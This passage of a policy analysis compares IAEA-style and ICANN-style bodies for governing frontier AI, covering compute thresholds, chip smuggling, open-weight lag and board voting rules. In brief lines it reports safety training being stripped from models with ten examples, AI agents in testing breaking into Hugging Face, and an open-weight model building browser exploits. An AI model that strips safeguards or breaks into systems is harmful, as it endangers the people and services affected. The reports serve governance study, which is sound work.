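|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes: few factories make them | Easy at the factory, harder after resale | Mostly, though a larger number of weaker chips can do the same work | Loosely: most chips do harmless work |
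| Data centres | Large ones are | Yes if large, because of their size and power use | Less so if training can spread over many sites | Loosely |
| Training compute | Yes, while it takes many chips | Only with records or monitoring | No: better methods reduce the amount needed | Moderately, and less each year |
| Model weights | Only while secret | Hardly: they are a file | A rival can train another model | Closely |
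| Measured capabilities | Nothing to withhold | Only by testing a finished model | Does not apply | Most closely |

Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. A few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). A regulator could count new chips as they leave the factory, but chips already sold are harder to find. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The total smuggled is probably much larger, since Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

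Data centres are useful because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of this computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. These two governments could therefore open more than four fifths of the total to inspection, if they were willing to include military sites.

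Inspectors can calculate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends it as the trigger for regulation because it is objective and a regulator can act on it before the model exists. It is only a proxy for what a model can do, since it measures the effort that went into training.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model. The weights of the best published models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that a state could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

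Capability tests measure the danger most directly, because they can show, for example, whether a model can break into a bank's computers. But testers need a finished model and can miss dangers they didn't think to test for. The best arrangement is probably to count chips and large data centres, use training compute to decide which projects need scrutiny, and adjust the compute limit over time using the results of capability tests.

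### How many chips a large training run needs

If an agreement forbade training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days to reach the limit. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in practice. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one such chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Chips twice as fast would halve the number needed, and so would a run twice as long.

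Including its share of the power for servers and cooling, an H100 draws somewhat more than a kilowatt. The 29,000 chips would therefore need over 30 megawatts, about as much as a small town, and a site that uses that much power is hard to hide.

The number of chips needed for a given capability shrinks as developers find better methods and data. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same capability takes about 9,600 chips after one year and 3,200 after two. Three is now a low estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derived about that figure from the falling price of running models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, from a study published in 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic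 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured the least compute that models needed to reach a level others had already reached, and suggests that the figure might be 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 14,500 | 7,200 |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 9,600 | 3,200 |
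| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2,900 | 290 |
| 60 times | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 480 | 8 |

At the tenfold rate, a run that needs as much power as a small town today would need only as much as a large office building in two years. Smaller smuggling operations would also matter to inspectors. If a chip costs $30,000, the $160 million network moved about 5,300 chips. That is less than a fifth of what the forbidden run needs now, but almost twice what it would need a year later. The suspected Malaysian trade would amount to 100,000 chips, already enough for three such runs.

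These rates are very uncertain. Researchers have few data points because developers often keep their training compute secret and most tests become too easy for new models within a few years. There are also two reasons to think a small, hidden project would benefit less than the table suggests. First, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the run, though it extrapolates from small experiments. The second reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Because distillation requires a stronger model, a limit that stopped everyone from training stronger models would also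 slow the developers who copy them.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators have already adopted compute thresholds, though theirs trigger duties for developers and do not forbid anything. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission uses 10²³ operations as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later training of the same model towards the total. Using the chips in the example, a 100-day run needs 29 chips to reach 10²³ operations and 2,900 to reach 10²⁵.

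The European threshold no longer separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the threshold. Epoch gives it a score of 126 on an index of capabilities. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores much higher, at 148, but falls below the threshold because Moonshot trained it with only 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

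Raising the threshold would make this worse, but there is also pressure to raise it. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. The threshold has to rise every year if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, but fall if it is meant to cover a fixed level of danger, so the drafters have to choose between these aims before they choose a number.

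*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests how a body concerned with danger could keep its compute threshold current. The body tests every new model on a broad set of capabilities. If models trained with 10²⁶ operations typically score 150, and a developer then reaches 150 with 10²⁵, the threshold drops to 10²⁵, or lower to allow for errors in the tests. Somebody has to be able to make this change quickly. In the EU, the Commission can update the threshold without a full vote of Parliament, which is convenient but leaves an important decision to officials.

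### What a training threshold leaves out

Developers can improve a model after training by letting it work longer on each answer, and none of that computing counts towards a training threshold. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can then run it. If letting a permitted model work longer made it dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor how people used their chips as well as who trained on them. Barnett adds that a dangerous amount of this computing might require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

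Small changes to a finished model also escape the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They succeeded with both a downloadable model and one accessed through OpenAI's interface.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and no regulator can recall them. A limit on who may train or sell a capable model therefore works only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

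Other measurements give a somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth.

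A body that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model has between three and ten months before anyone can download something similar. One open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has already built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, in a controlled test reported by Bogaart and colleagues. A rule against publishing the most dangerous weights would lengthen the delay, but governments are reluctant to adopt one. Mozilla reported that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

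### Whether AI is too unlike nuclear technology

In 2023 Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argued that the IAEA's methods would not work for AI. A country without plutonium or enriched uranium physically cannot build a bomb, they wrote, but AI is essentially software and would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as more developers publish their models. They preferred to regulate AI products as the United States regulates medicines, with testing and a gradual launch. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, took a similar view in October 2026. He told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible because advanced projects may be secret and the technology spreads quickly to many users (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

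Supporters of chip controls, such as Belfield, reply that inspectors can monitor training instead of software. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, nearly all from a few factories, so AI does have a physical bottleneck. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if it concentrates on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour governing AI through computing power, but they concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear parallel.

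For training, the reply convincingly answers Afina and Lewis's claim that AI lacks a bottleneck. It is unconvincing for finished models because it doesn't answer their point about published software. Their own alternative, a licence to sell a product, doesn't address harm during development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still in testing.

The amount of uranium in a bomb has stayed roughly constant for decades, while the computing needed for a given AI capability may be falling tenfold a year. The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If both trends continued for two years, a forbidden run would need a hundredth of the computing, and the industry would be adding six times as much each quarter. The run's share of new supply would then be more than 600 times smaller.

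Chip controls can therefore delay advanced AI, but they cannot work for decades as uranium controls have. Barnett thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research into more efficient methods. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because governments would have to monitor what scientists work on and publish. The restrictions would also become less effective as AI systems took over the research.

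### Signs that a control point is failing

The clearest sign is a model that used less compute than the limit but performs as well as models that exceeded it. A body that gave every notable model the same tests would see this within weeks, whereas one that only collected compute figures might never notice.

Another sign is a growing number of missing chips. The body could define its own significant quantity as the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run between two inspections. With inspections every 100 days, the figure would start at 29,000. Suppose factories have made two million chips and inspectors can locate all but 10,000. The missing chips could not complete the run within 100 days, so the loss looks tolerable. A year later, at the tenfold rate, the significant quantity is 2,900, and the same 10,000 chips could complete three runs between inspections. The IAEA can keep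 the same figure for decades, but an AI body would have to recalculate its own at least once a year.

The body should also watch how developers train their models. If they learn to train across many small sites linked over the internet, a limit on large data centres won't cover them. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size at which monitoring begins, which would subject more universities and ordinary firms to monitoring. New chip factories outside the agreement would also be a warning sign, as would a permitted model that became dangerous just by running for longer.

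For open weights, the body can usefully compare the delay with the time it needs to act. If the body needs six months to test a model, agree on a response and change the rules, and open-weight models are three months behind, the ability will be public before the rules change. With a shared register, the body would only need to count the developers and websites still using it.

Some of these failures are hard to repair. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse an advance in training methods or the release of a dangerous model, and difficult to recover chips that have spread too widely. The agreement should therefore state in advance which findings will force a review, such as a model below the limit that performs as well as one above it, or a number of missing chips equal to half a significant quantity. Otherwise members will lose time arguing about whether the control point has failed.

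## Setting it up as a treaty organisation run by governments

Once an AI body has something to measure, someone has to set a limit, revise it as methods improve and decide whether a member has broken it. In a treaty organisation, governments make these decisions, usually through a small board that acts for a much larger membership. The IAEA has worked this way since 1957 under its founding treaty, the Statute.

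### Who runs the IAEA

Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. Under the IAEA Statute, the conference elects most of the Board of Governors, admits new members on the Board's recommendation, and approves the budget and the choice of Director General. On most other matters it can only make recommendations. If it rejects the Board's budget, it cannot write its own and has to send the budget back with comments for the Board to revise.

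The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, carries out the agency's functions. It appoints the Director General for a four-year term and supervises the secretariat, the permanent staff under the Director General. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and they must keep the industrial secrets they learn at work. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board, where governments decide whether a state has broken its agreement.

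States join the Board by designation or election. Each year the outgoing Board designates ten states that it judges the "most advanced" in nuclear technology, and mining or processing uranium and other source materials counts towards this. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. Three regions have none, so 13 seats are filled by designation. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Twenty of these seats belong to particular regions, and groups of regions share the other two. In September 2026 the conference elected 11 states, including Angola, Honduras and New Zealand, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026).

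An elected member has to leave when its term ends, but the Board can designate the same advanced states every year. Mayhew's history of the Board's composition, *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), reports that the United States described the designated states in 1969 as "de facto permanent members". The Statute does not define "most advanced". In the 1990s a group of experts drew up criteria but could not agree on how to weight them.

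### Counting the votes

| Decision | Who makes it | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the budget | Board, then General Conference | Two thirds in both |
| Finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement | Board | Simple |
| Choice of Director General | Board, then General Conference | Two thirds on the Board, under its own rules; simple in the conference |
| Admission of a new member | Board, then General Conference | Simple in both |
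| Suspension of a member | Board, then General Conference | Simple on the Board; two thirds in the conference |
| Amendment of the Statute | General Conference, then national ratification | Two thirds of the votes, then two thirds of all members |

If all 35 Board members vote, a simple majority is 18 votes and a two-thirds majority is 24, so 12 opponents can defeat a two-thirds decision. The 13 reserved members could therefore block the budget, which needs two thirds, with one vote to spare, but they could not block a finding that a state had broken its agreement, because that needs only 18 votes and there are 22 elected members.

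Abstentions lower the number of votes needed, since only members present and voting count. In 2009 Yukiya Amano became Director General with 23 votes to 11 and one abstention. If that member had voted, he would have needed 24. If ten elected members abstained on a finding, 25 votes would remain, and the 13 reserved members would be a majority on their own.

Two other rules matter as much as the majorities. First, the Board needs two thirds of its members present to make a decision, so any 12 states can prevent one by staying away. Second, the Board can vote by simple majority to add to the list of decisions that require a two-thirds majority. Eighteen members could add findings of violation to that list, which would let the reserved group block them. An AI treaty should define the list in its own text and set the quorum low enough that the states under inspection cannot prevent a decision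 by staying away.

### What inspection costs

On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA. In the early 2020s the agency spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, and between 800 and 1,000 staff and contractors worked on them. Governments funded additional safeguards work through voluntary contributions. Members fund the regular budget on a scale modelled on the UN's, which is based mainly on national income, and the United States pays about a quarter.

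The IAEA's annual safeguards budget is small by the standards of the AI industry. At $30,000 a chip, the 29,000 chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $870 million, about five times that budget. Governments could afford an AI inspectorate of similar size, although its staff would need different skills.

### The founding bargain

The UN's first attempt at nuclear control began with inspection. Its Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, argued for six years about how much access inspectors should have, and the UN dissolved it in 1952 with almost nothing agreed. Eisenhower's proposal the following year put assistance first, which gave many more countries a reason to join. The commission might have failed even if it had done the same, because the Cold War would have made any agreement difficult.

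Under the Statute, a state that wants a reactor or a laboratory can ask the agency for help, and the agency can arrange for another member to supply fuel and equipment. The Board considers whether the project is useful, safe and properly funded. If the Board approves, the state promises not to use the help for any military purpose and admits inspectors, who may see any places and data they need to check this. If the state breaks its promise and does not correct the breach, the agency can stop the assistance and take back the materials.

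Most suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly, so the agency never became the world's main source of nuclear fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty extended the bargain in 1970. States without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and the treaty recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and did not have to accept the same safeguards.

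An AI agreement would place the burden on different countries than the nuclear treaty does. Inspectors would work mostly in the United States and China, because most of the computing power is there. Neither country needs technical assistance, but each would gain assurance that the other is also holding back. Countries without a frontier developer have little to inspect today. They would have to promise to report large data centres and track imported chips, a much smaller concession than giving up the option of building nuclear weapons. An AI treaty therefore needs one bargain between the two leading powers and another with everyone else.

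Access to frontier models, which Altman offered in his July 2026 proposal, is the obvious incentive for the second bargain, but its value is limited because a country that refuses can download an open-weight model three to ten months behind. Computing time would be worth more, since nobody can copy a chip. The agency could let members' scientists use monitored data centres remotely. If a member broke the rules, the agency could cut off its access within minutes, which is much easier than recovering uranium from an unwilling government. Early warning of software flaws would also be attractive, especially to governments that cannot find the flaws themselves, but withholding it as a punishment would leave hospitals and power stations exposed.

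The benefits have to be reliable enough for governments to plan around. If companies can withdraw a model whenever they like, a country that has opened its data centres to inspection could lose what it got in return. The treaty should require the states that host developers to maintain an agreed level of service, and it should specify which violations allow the agency to suspend that service.

### Who would sit on an AI board

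The IAEA's members argued from the beginning about how to allocate seats on its governing body. When the United States circulated a draft Statute in 1955, Israel replied that no other major organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose one. According to Mayhew, a working group tested six ways to distribute seats among the regions in 1988 and concluded that no single factor could give an ideal result. Each of the six methods has an equivalent for AI.

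| Factor the IAEA group tested | Equivalent for AI | Who would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states in each region | The same | Africa and other regions with many states | Unrelated to where the AI is |
| Population | The same | India, China, Indonesia | Gives the United States little reason to join |
| Nuclear power | Computing capacity | The United States and China | Foreign companies own some of a country's data centres |
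| Nuclear research | Frontier developers and researchers | The United States and China | Hard to measure |
| Production of source materials | Production of chips and the machines that make them | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan | Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state |
| Financial contribution | The same | The United States, China, Japan, Germany | Seats would appear to be for sale |

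Computing capacity is the closest match to the IAEA's test, but countries other than the United States and China have together received only about 18 per cent of it since 2022. If the ten countries with the most capacity got reserved seats, the eight below the United States and China would share at most that 18 per cent, so the tenth could have no more than 2.25 per cent.

A treaty could instead reserve a seat for each country with enough chips for a forbidden training run. That would be a mistake if training keeps getting more efficient, because fewer chips would be needed each year and most industrial countries would soon qualify. A ranking would at least keep the number of reserved seats fixed.

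The treaty also has to say whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American. Counting it for the host country makes more sense, because only the host can admit inspectors. Countries that make essential chips or machines should also qualify for a board seat, since they can withhold supplies from a violator. Czechoslovakia and Portugal sat on the first IAEA Board as producers of source materials. Taiwan is a harder case, because its factories are indispensable but China would oppose its membership. A separate agreement with Taiwan's authorities and chip companies may be the only practical way to count chips there.

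The split between reserved and elected seats needs to fit the majority required for decisions. Suppose an AI board has 21 seats, seven of them reserved, and decides by a two-thirds majority. Blocking a decision then takes eight votes, so the reserved members need at least one elected ally. On the IAEA's Board, the reserved members can block a decision on their own. This matters more for AI because the reserved members would be the main ones inspected, whereas the leading nuclear powers mostly supervised the inspection of others.

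The United States and China would still have only two of the 21 votes, despite having more than four fifths of the computing power. Neither is likely to let the other members change the limit against its wishes. The treaty could require both countries' consent to change the limit, but give neither a veto over a finding that it had exceeded the limit. It should also bar members from voting on their own cases, which the IAEA's Statute does not do.

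### Companies and experts

Only states can join the IAEA, and nuclear companies reach the Board through their governments. The same rule for AI would leave out the people who know most about the systems. But a treaty organisation can include them. In the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and all four vote separately.

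Copying this arrangement would give employers' votes to more than a hundred countries that have no frontier developer, so most of those votes would represent companies that use AI. Giving votes to the few frontier developers instead would let them decide on rules and inspections that affect their profits. It would be safer to give developers seats on a technical committee that has no vote. They could comment on a proposed rule before the board decided, and the board would have to publish its reasons for rejecting their advice. Independent researchers and groups that represent the public need seats on the same committee, or the board will hear mostly from the industry. A company should also be able to contest a finding about its own data centre.

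Hiring is a more immediate problem, because AI companies pay their best researchers many times what an international organisation pays its staff. But the agency would need such people mainly to test models and interpret training records, since accountants can trace chip sales and electrical engineers can check a data centre's power use. Hiring 50 of these specialists at €500,000 each would cost €25 million a year, about a sixth of what the IAEA spends on safeguards.

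The IAEA's Statute lets the Board set pay, and an AI treaty should do the same so that the agency can offer specialists competitive salaries without a treaty amendment. National AI safety institutes could lend experts for a few years. Companies could lend experts too, but an inspector who expects to return to a company has a reason not to offend it. The agency could bar borrowed staff from inspecting their employer or its competitors, and make permanent staff wait before joining a company they had inspected.

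Under the Statute, competence comes first in recruitment, followed by members' financial contributions and the importance of recruiting from as many countries as possible. The same order would be sensible for an AI agency. If it had to fill technical posts by national quota, it would struggle to find enough specialists outside the few countries where they work. But China would distrust the agency's findings if nearly all its experts were American, so the agency would need to train people from other countries from the start.

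### Slow amendments

IAEA members have to approve an amendment by two thirds of the votes at the General Conference, and then two thirds of all members have to ratify it. The first expansion of the Board, from 23 to 25 seats, took effect about 16 months after the conference approved it in 1961. The second, to 34, took about 32 months. In 1999 the conference approved a third, from 35 seats to 43, and it is still not in force.

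By 2025, the 1999 amendment had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed. Acceptances rose by about one a year from 2017 to 2025, while the number required rose by about 1.3 a year from 2007 to 2025 because new states kept joining the agency. If both trends continue, the amendment will never take effect. It also requires a list assigning every member to a region, and 90 per cent of those voting have to approve that list. Arab governments objected to including Israel in the Middle East group, and the Board has never adopted a list.

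Even the 16-month amendment would be too slow for a compute threshold. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall about twentyfold in that time.

But there is a good reason to make amendment difficult. An IAEA amendment binds all members, including those that voted against it, and a state that refuses to accept one can only withdraw. Governments would be reluctant to admit inspectors if a narrow majority could later widen the inspectors' powers. The agency can also adapt without amending its Statute. The Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote in 1962, after the conference failed to elect an African country. China took a reserved seat in 1984, six years before the amendment creating that seat came into force. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, is a separate agreement that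 each state can choose to sign.

An AI treaty could be stable but quick to update if it kept its purpose and the inspectors' powers in the main text and the compute threshold in an annex. The board could change the threshold by a two-thirds vote, with the consent of the United States and China, within limits set by the treaty, such as lowering it by at most a factor of ten each year. National legislatures would know in advance how far the threshold could change without their approval.

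### Blocs, payers and unequal members

Cold War politics shaped the Board for decades. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained that the West had an "automatic voting majority" and suggested dividing the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. The General Conference of September 2026 agreed on none of the five resolutions that traditionally set the secretariat's priorities, according to a statement by Russia's mission reported in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reports the Egyptian foreign ministry's announcement that the conference did adopt an Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the region.

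Blocs are useful because about 180 countries cannot negotiate every sentence together. Regional groups settle a common position and take turns in the elected seats. Members can also make decisions despite disagreement if they are willing to vote. The conference approved the second expansion of the Board by 54 votes to nine, over Soviet opposition, and in 2026 the Board passed a resolution reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. An AI body should avoid a custom of acting only by consensus, because the state under investigation could then block any finding.

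Large contributors can also exert influence by withholding money. An IAEA member loses its vote only when its unpaid contributions reach the total it owed for the previous two years. A state that pays a quarter of the budget could therefore withhold almost half of one year's budget and still vote. In late 2025 members owed about €135 million, which threatened operations and the payroll.

The usual defence of the IAEA's reliance on a few rich countries is that they can afford to pay more and that their money buys no extra votes. In 1977 the United States argued that financial support should count in the distribution of Board seats, but it had dropped the argument by 1983. An AI body could depend less on a few governments if it were funded partly by a small levy on advanced chips. At $100 a chip, sales of two million chips a year would raise $200 million, more than the IAEA spends on safeguards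 from its regular budget. Governments should collect the levy at the factory, because a body funded by voluntary payments from companies would come to depend on those companies instead.

The oldest complaint is that the agency divides its members into those with nuclear technology and those without. During the drafting of the Statute, India warned that control by a few industrial countries could produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. The Board has also become less representative as the agency has grown. It included 38 per cent of members in 1957 (23 of 60) and now includes 19 per cent (35 of about 180). Some states cannot stand for election because no regional group has admitted them. Kazakhstan tried for over 30 years before it joined the Far East group in 2025, and Mayhew counts 12 members that still have no group.

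India itself accepted part of the case for reserved seats when its delegate agreed in 1969 that the Board had to represent regions fairly and continuously include the most advanced states. The agency could have done little without those states' material and knowledge. The United States later argued that a Board of 44 would cost more and find it harder to reach consensus. That argument supports a small board, but it does not justify letting the existing members choose who holds the reserved seats.

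For AI, an independent auditor could rank countries by published criteria every two years, and a country that fell below the cutoff would lose its reserved seat. The treaty should assign each country to a region when that country joins, so that its neighbours cannot keep it out of elections. Even then, most countries would spend years off the board. They should be able to attend board meetings, read the inspection reports except for trade secrets, and put a question on the board's agenda if enough of them agree.

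## Setting it up as a private body run by stakeholders

A private corporation could also write rules for AI, with companies, engineers, users and governments all taking part. ICANN has worked this way since 1998, and the internet's naming system has kept running while most of the world came online. Participants still disagree about whether ICANN serves the public or the domain name industry, and they would have the same doubt about whether an AI body that gave developers a vote served the public or the AI industry.

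### From an engineer's notebook to a corporation

In 1972 the computer scientist Jon Postel began recording technical numbers for the Arpanet, a US Defense Department network, in a notebook. ICANN traces its history to this list, which grew into the central registry for the internet's names and numbers. Postel and a few other engineers looked after it informally. This informal arrangement became awkward in the 1990s, when businesses came online and adding a new domain ending could affect trademarks and profits. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025), Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in the disputes that followed, says the engineers were extremely competent but were making policy about markets.

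The Clinton administration wanted a system of private contracts rather than a takeover by national regulators or the UN's telecommunications agency. It invited the internet community to form a non-profit to run the system. Postel chose the first directors, "somewhat secretly" in Mueller's account, and ICANN was formed on 30 September 1998. Mueller and others wanted an elected board. The Commerce Department agreed, and approved ICANN on the understanding that it would create a membership with some role in choosing directors.

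Internet users around the world elected five of ICANN's directors in 2000. One was Karl Auerbach, a California lawyer and a critic of the corporation. In a comment on CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*, he recalled suing for 18 months to see its financial ledgers while he sat on its board. Mueller says the other directors kept the critics out of decisions, and ICANN then abolished the elections. It offered working groups, committees and comment periods instead, which were open to anyone, but the public could no longer vote a director out.

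### How the United States gave up control

The Commerce Department kept its contract with ICANN for 18 years, partly because few people trusted ICANN to govern itself. Other governments complained that Washington had special power over a body that was supposed to belong to everyone. Their pressure grew at a UN telecommunications conference in 2012, and again in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The revelations made US control harder to defend, even though the surveillance did not depend on the ICANN contract. In 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN's participants made ICANN more accountable and produced a plan that did not put other governments in charge.

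Republican opponents, led by Senator Ted Cruz, argued that authoritarian governments would gain influence over ICANN and use it to censor the internet. In earlier budgets, Congress had barred the department from spending money on the handover, but in September 2016 it passed a funding bill without the ban (Rosenzweig, *The ICANN and IANA Transition End Game II*, 2016). Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada then sued, two days before the contract was due to end. The government replied that it had confirmed its decision on 16 August and that the states had waited six weeks to object. Technology trade associations and the Internet Society's *IANA Amicus Brief* (2016) supported the government.

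The judge refused to stop the handover. He found that the states were unlikely to win and had not shown a substantial threat of irreparable injury (Murphy, 2016, *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed*). The contract expired on 1 October (Strickling, 2016, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*). The states dropped their case two weeks later (*IANA Transition*, 2016).

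Raustiala (2023), in *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*, calls the United States' surrender of its authority over internet names and numbers an abdication. A government that delegates authority keeps final control over the terms, but the United States gave up its authority for good. Raustiala argues that the Obama administration did so deliberately, to keep the system away from intergovernmental bodies in which authoritarian states have a vote. The decision may have been wise, but Congress never voted to approve it and only failed to prevent it. An AI body could start under a similar government contract, but the law authorising the contract should require a legislative vote before officials let the contract lapse.

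### How a policy becomes binding

Policies for generic endings such as .com start in the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), whose council has 20 votes in two houses. Registries and registrars, the firms that run the endings and sell the names, have six of the seven votes in one house. Business users and non-commercial groups each have six votes in the other. ICANN's nominating committee appoints the remaining voting member of each house.

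Suppose some council members want registrars to check the identity of everyone who buys a domain name. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), a quarter of each house, or a majority of one house, can ask for a report on the issue. Staff have 45 days to draft it, and ICANN's lawyer advises on whether the subject falls within the corporation's mission. If the council votes to proceed, a working group writes a proposal, invites public comments and sends a final version back to the council.

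A proposal wins a supermajority in the council if two thirds of each house vote for it, or three quarters of one house and a majority of the other. The board must then adopt it unless more than two thirds of its voting directors, or at least 11 of the 16, decide that it is against the interests of ICANN or its community. If the proposal won less support in the council, a simple majority of the board can reject it.

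Contracts make the policy binding. Each registry and registrar has promised to follow policies that ICANN adopts later, and registrars pass the relevant duties on to their customers. A rule can therefore apply to a shopkeeper in Kenya who buys a .com name, although Kenya's parliament never voted on it. The companies accept this open-ended promise because they need access to the root zone and have a large say in the policies. The council can't pass a policy without at least a majority of the smaller house, so registries and registrars can block any policy if they vote together. The larger house also has a veto, but neither of its two groups has a majority of its votes.

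Governments have less power. Their officials cannot be directors, and the Governmental Advisory Committee, which any national government can join, sends only a non-voting liaison to the board. The committee can advise the board on public policy. If no member formally objects to the advice, the board needs 60 per cent of its directors, or ten votes, to reject it. The board already needs nine votes to act on policies that substantially affect others, so in those cases the advice raises the threshold by only one vote, and a single government can prevent even that by objecting. The board must also explain a rejection and try to find an acceptable compromise.

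### Removing directors and challenging decisions

The 2016 reforms created the Empowered Community, a legal association of five groups representing generic domain endings, country endings such as .de, the regional registries of internet numbers, individual users, and governments. The Community formally appoints every director except ICANN's president, but it must appoint the people the various groups and the nominating committee choose.

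Three of the five groups can remove a director chosen by the nominating committee, provided no more than one group is opposed. Four groups can recall the whole board, except the president. A group can also remove a director it nominated, which for the GNSO requires the support of three quarters of its council and three quarters of the house that chose the director. Before taking office, each of these directors signs a conditional resignation that takes effect once the removal is final, so a director cannot stay in office by contesting the result.

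The Community can also reject budgets and must approve changes to the most important bylaws. In May 2026 such a change triggered a public forum, which had to take place within 30 days or at ICANN's next meeting (NRO, 2026). If the board acts on unanimous advice from governments and the other groups challenge the result, governments cannot vote on the challenge because they have already influenced the decision.

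People disagree about how much this is worth. John Curran, who heads the registry of internet numbers for North America, said in reply to CircleID's article that the Community's powers are legally enforceable and that ICANN's directors behave accordingly. Auerbach answered that outsiders may be able to replace directors but have little ability to overturn the directors' decisions. If Auerbach is right, the power is clumsy, because four groups would have to dismiss almost the entire leadership to punish a single bad decision.

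A person or company directly harmed by an ICANN decision has another remedy, the Independent Review Process. The claimant and ICANN each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The panel reviews the facts afresh and decides whether ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. It should rule within six months, and courts can enforce the ruling. But the panel cannot replace ICANN's reasonable business judgment with its own or hear disputes about who runs a country's domain, such as .uk.

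ICANN's bylaws also require regular reviews of its work by teams drawn from its participants. In February 2026 the board proposed suspending the requirement to start some of these reviews, because participants were concerned that ICANN was not complying with it (ICANN, 2026). The board sought public comment on the change, and the Community could still reject it. Even so, a private body that falls behind on its duties can propose changing them, which a company under a national regulator usually cannot do.

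### Four tests of ICANN's independence

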